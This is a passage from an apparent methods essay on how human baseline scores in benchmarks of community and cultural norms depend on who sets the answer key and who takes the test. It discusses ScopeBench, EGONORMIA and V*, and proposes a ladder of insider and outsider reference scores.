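|a + r − 1| ≤ b ≤ 1 − |a − r|.

With r at 72.5%, the possible scores are:

| Accuracy on the outsiders' key | Lowest possible with insiders | Highest possible with insiders |
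|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| 72.5% | 45% | 100% |
| 80% | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Above 72.5%, each point a model gains on the outsiders' key lowers the highest score it could get from insiders by one point. The benchmark can't show whether a developer who raises a model's score from 80% to 90% has made it better or worse for the community.

Resnick and colleagues give a special case of this result. If a key is right on 90% of items, a classifier that scores 90% on it could be right on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them. An evaluator could narrow the range by assuming that the model's errors are unrelated to where the keys differ, in which case a model with 90% on the outsiders' key would score 68% with insiders. Resnick and colleagues consider that kind of assumption unsafe, because people and programs may react to different features of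 a text. It seems especially unlikely to hold for norms, since a model that has read mostly what outsiders write will probably make the outsiders' mistakes.

The same reasoning shows when an outsiders' key can be trusted to rank two models. In the worst case, the leading model is right and the other is wrong on every disputed post by the outsiders' key, and the community's key reverses each of those results. The ranking is therefore certain to hold only if the lead is more than twice the rate at which the keys disagree. If they disagree on 27.5% of posts, the lead must exceed 55 points, and hardly any two serious models would be that far apart. If they disagree on 5%, a lead of more than 10 points is enough.

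These limits apply to two particular keys. Some of the disagreement in ModelCitizens comes from using panels of three, so keys from larger panels would probably agree more often and narrow the range. If the keys agreed on 90% of posts, a model that scored 90% with outsiders would score at least 80% with insiders. With more than two labels, a model can match neither key on a post where the keys disagree, and the lower limit is a + r − 1, or zero if that is negative.

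### Who set the key and who took the test

Many benchmarks have a key from one set of people and a human score from another. What the human score measures depends on both:

| | Outsiders set the key | Insiders set the key |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders take the test | How far outsiders agree with each other | How much outsiders know about the group |
| Insiders take the test | How far the group's view matches outsiders' | How far the group agrees with itself |

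Only the bottom right cell is a plausible ceiling for knowledge of a group's norms.

*ScopeBench* belongs mostly in the top right. Its 2,348 culture-specific norms cover 49 countries, and researchers with lived experience of each culture checked them. For the human score, its two trained annotators answered samples of the questions, and a third person settled their disagreements. The paper doesn't report where these three people came from, but they could belong to only a few of the 49 countries.

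In the first task, people and models decided whether a norm is universal or specific to a culture. People scored 94%, and the best model, Llama 3.1-70B, scored 98.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because people judged 100 norms, half of them universal, while the models judged all 3,323, of which 29% were universal. Based on the published error rates, Llama 3.1-70B would score about 98.5% on an even mix, still above the human score. GPT-4.1 would fall from 77% to 63%, because it called most universal norms culture-specific. The human score is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 norms, and its plausible range is roughly 88% to 97%.

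The 94% is also a combined score, from two annotators and a third person who settled their disagreements. The two annotators' kappa of 0.78 implies that they initially disagreed on about 11 of the 100 norms. By a rough calculation, their individual scores averaged between 88% and 95%.

It is also unclear how much cultural knowledge this task needs. The universal norms came from sources such as human rights treaties, medical ethics codes and safety benchmarks, and the specific ones came largely from surveys and collections of customs. A person or a model could often tell the two apart by their style. For example, someone who knows nothing about the cultures in the test could still recognize "No one shall be subjected to torture" as treaty language.

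The second task, which needed more knowledge, asked which of four countries a norm came from, with options for "universal" and "none of the above". The human answers were right for 92% of universal norms but only 78% of specific ones. They gave the wrong country for 12% of specific norms, about the same as the best models and far less than the worst, at 32%. Most of the human mistakes were between countries in the same region. The 78% is a respectable result for people guessing about dozens of countries, but it would be strange to treat it as a ceiling on what people know, since a Kenyan would presumably recognize far more than 78% of the Kenyan norms. Testing this would require at least one person from each country, answering only about that country.

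In another version, people answered yes or no for each country separately, and their accuracy was 85%. Each specific norm belongs to only one of the four countries shown, and each universal norm belongs to none, so someone who said "no" every time would score about 82%, if the 85% counts individual answers and the sample had the same mix of norms as the full dataset. The paper also compares how often people and models tied a specific norm to a wrong country, which was 8% for people and 3% for the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But that model also failed to recognize the correct country 78% of the time, so its 3% rate mostly reflects how rarely it said "yes".

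The human score in *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is harder to place in this scheme. People and models watch short first-person videos and judge what the person filming should do next, and why. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. People got both answers right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested. Newer models have probably closed some of the gap.

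A language model wrote the candidate answers, and two human validators confirmed or corrected the right one. The researchers decided when the validators disagreed. They aimed for high agreement between people and rejected 58% of the initial items. The 92.4% therefore shows that people who take the test mostly agree with the validators on questions chosen partly for being easy to agree on. The main text doesn't say where the validators or the test-takers lived. Where they lived may not matter much for a question about pulling someone out of mud, but it matters more for personal space, one of the seven categories. The videos come from a range of cultures, and Rezaei and colleagues note that acceptable distances depend on cultural expectations. A high human score wouldn't reveal whether the people in a video would have stood closer together than the validators thought proper.

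### What an outsider's score is good for

Outsiders' scores still have uses, and for some decisions they are the right comparison.

First, outsiders' scores show whether a test is usable. If attentive outsiders can't tell what a post is about or what the options mean, the items are probably badly written, and the evaluator can find this out without taking up the regulars' time. EGONORMIA's human score of 92.4% is good evidence that its questions make sense and that its videos contain enough information to answer them by the validators' standards.

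Outsiders' scores can also measure how much the supplied material reveals. Suppose outsiders match the regulars on 55% of posts when they see only the text, and on 68% after reading the forum's rules and the surrounding thread. The material raised their score by 13 points. A model that scores 68% with the same material may only have read it carefully, but one that scores 80% must have had another source of information, such as old posts in its training data.

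A human ceiling set by outsiders is most practical for deciding whether to replace those outsiders with a model. A company whose moderators have never used the forum wants to know whether a model would do better than they do. Resnick and colleagues separate the evaluation panel, whose labels determine the score, from the benchmark panel, whose performance the model has to match, and the two can come from different populations. In their example from teaching, a professor's grades could be the standard while students who grade each other's work are the comparison. For the forum, regulars would form the evaluation panel and moderators the benchmark panel.

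Resnick and colleagues express the result as a rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel that outperforms the model. Suppose a model matches the regulars' key on 80% of posts. One outsider from the earlier panel scores 70%, and three voting together score about 74%. Larger panels never exceed 75%, because the outsiders share the same misreadings. No number of outsiders can match the model, but a single regular, who scores 90%, beats it. The company would be right to prefer the model to its moderators, but it shouldn't tell the regulars that the model understands their norms better than people do.

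For this purpose, the test-takers have to resemble the moderators. A crowdworker who sees a post without its thread and has never read the company's policy is a poor substitute for a trained moderator with access to both, even though neither is a member of the forum.

### What to report about the people

Reporting standards for human baselines cover much of the information needed to tell these cases apart. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Evaluators should also report any differences between the human and model versions of the test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

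By these standards, *ScopeBench* does fairly well on numbers and qualifications. It gives less detail about how its two annotators were recruited and doesn't mention whether they could look anything up. For a test of norms, qualifications should also include whether each annotator belongs to the group and for how long, which degrees and language certificates don't show.

Kang and colleagues show how much such details can matter even when group membership doesn't. The V* benchmark has questions about small details in large pictures, and its published human score is 99%. In their own experiment, people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 61% on a sample of these questions, each with only two options. The pictures were shown at a fixed size, and some of the details were probably too small to see. On one question, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly,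 but at most two of five people did in any viewing condition.

This doesn't show that the models understood the picture better than a person with a magnifying glass would. Kang and colleagues advise evaluators to let people zoom in or to label the human score "display-limited". An outsider's score on a norms test should have a similar label.

### A ladder of reference scores

Several human scores on the same answer key can separate the difficulty of the material from a lack of local knowledge or disagreement within the group, which a single score can't do. Suppose an evaluator recruits 42 forum regulars and randomly splits them in half. The first half's majority verdicts become the key, and everyone else takes the test. The forum divides 90 to 10 on one third of the posts, 70 to 30 on another third and 60 to 40 on the rest.

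| Who takes the test | What they do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, uninformed | Sees only the post and predicts what most regulars would say | 55% |
| Outsider, informed | Does the same after reading the rules and the thread | 68% |
| Single insider | Gives their own verdict | 72% |
| Insider predicting the group | Predicts what most regulars would say | 82% |
| Other half of the insider panel | Give their own verdicts, merged by majority | 89% |

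The scores for the single insider and the other half of the panel follow from how the forum divides. The other three are invented.

A model that scores 75% on this test beats the single insider, so a press release could call it better than humans, but it is seven points behind a regular who, like the model, is trying to predict the group. Outsiders are also predicting the group, so the fair comparison for them is with the insiders who predict it. The difference between 68% and 82% measures what regulars know that isn't in the rules or the thread.

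The rungs won't always come in this order. An informed outsider who is good at guessing the majority could outscore a single insider, for the same reason that one model estimate in Amin and colleagues' experiment was about as accurate as several women's own verdicts. A predictor could also score above the top rung. If it always gave the majority view of the whole forum, it would score 93%, more than the other half of the panel, which sometimes sides with the minority by chance. BEST is an estimate of this 93%.

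Few benchmarks report more than one rung, though some could have done so without recruiting anyone new. Kumar and colleagues' judges included both regular users of a subreddit and newcomers who had browsed it for a few minutes. Scoring them separately would have given one score for insiders and another for informed outsiders, with both predicting the group. In CARE, the most upvoted comment's 0.68 match with the community's attitude is something like a single insider's score, although the votes had already selected that comment for popularity.

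The evaluator can also use the top rung to check whether the answer key is good enough. With only ten regulars, two halves of five would agree on 76% of posts, and even the perfect predictor would score only about 84%. It might then be hard to tell a good model from an excellent one, and finding more regulars would improve the test more than adding any number of outsiders.
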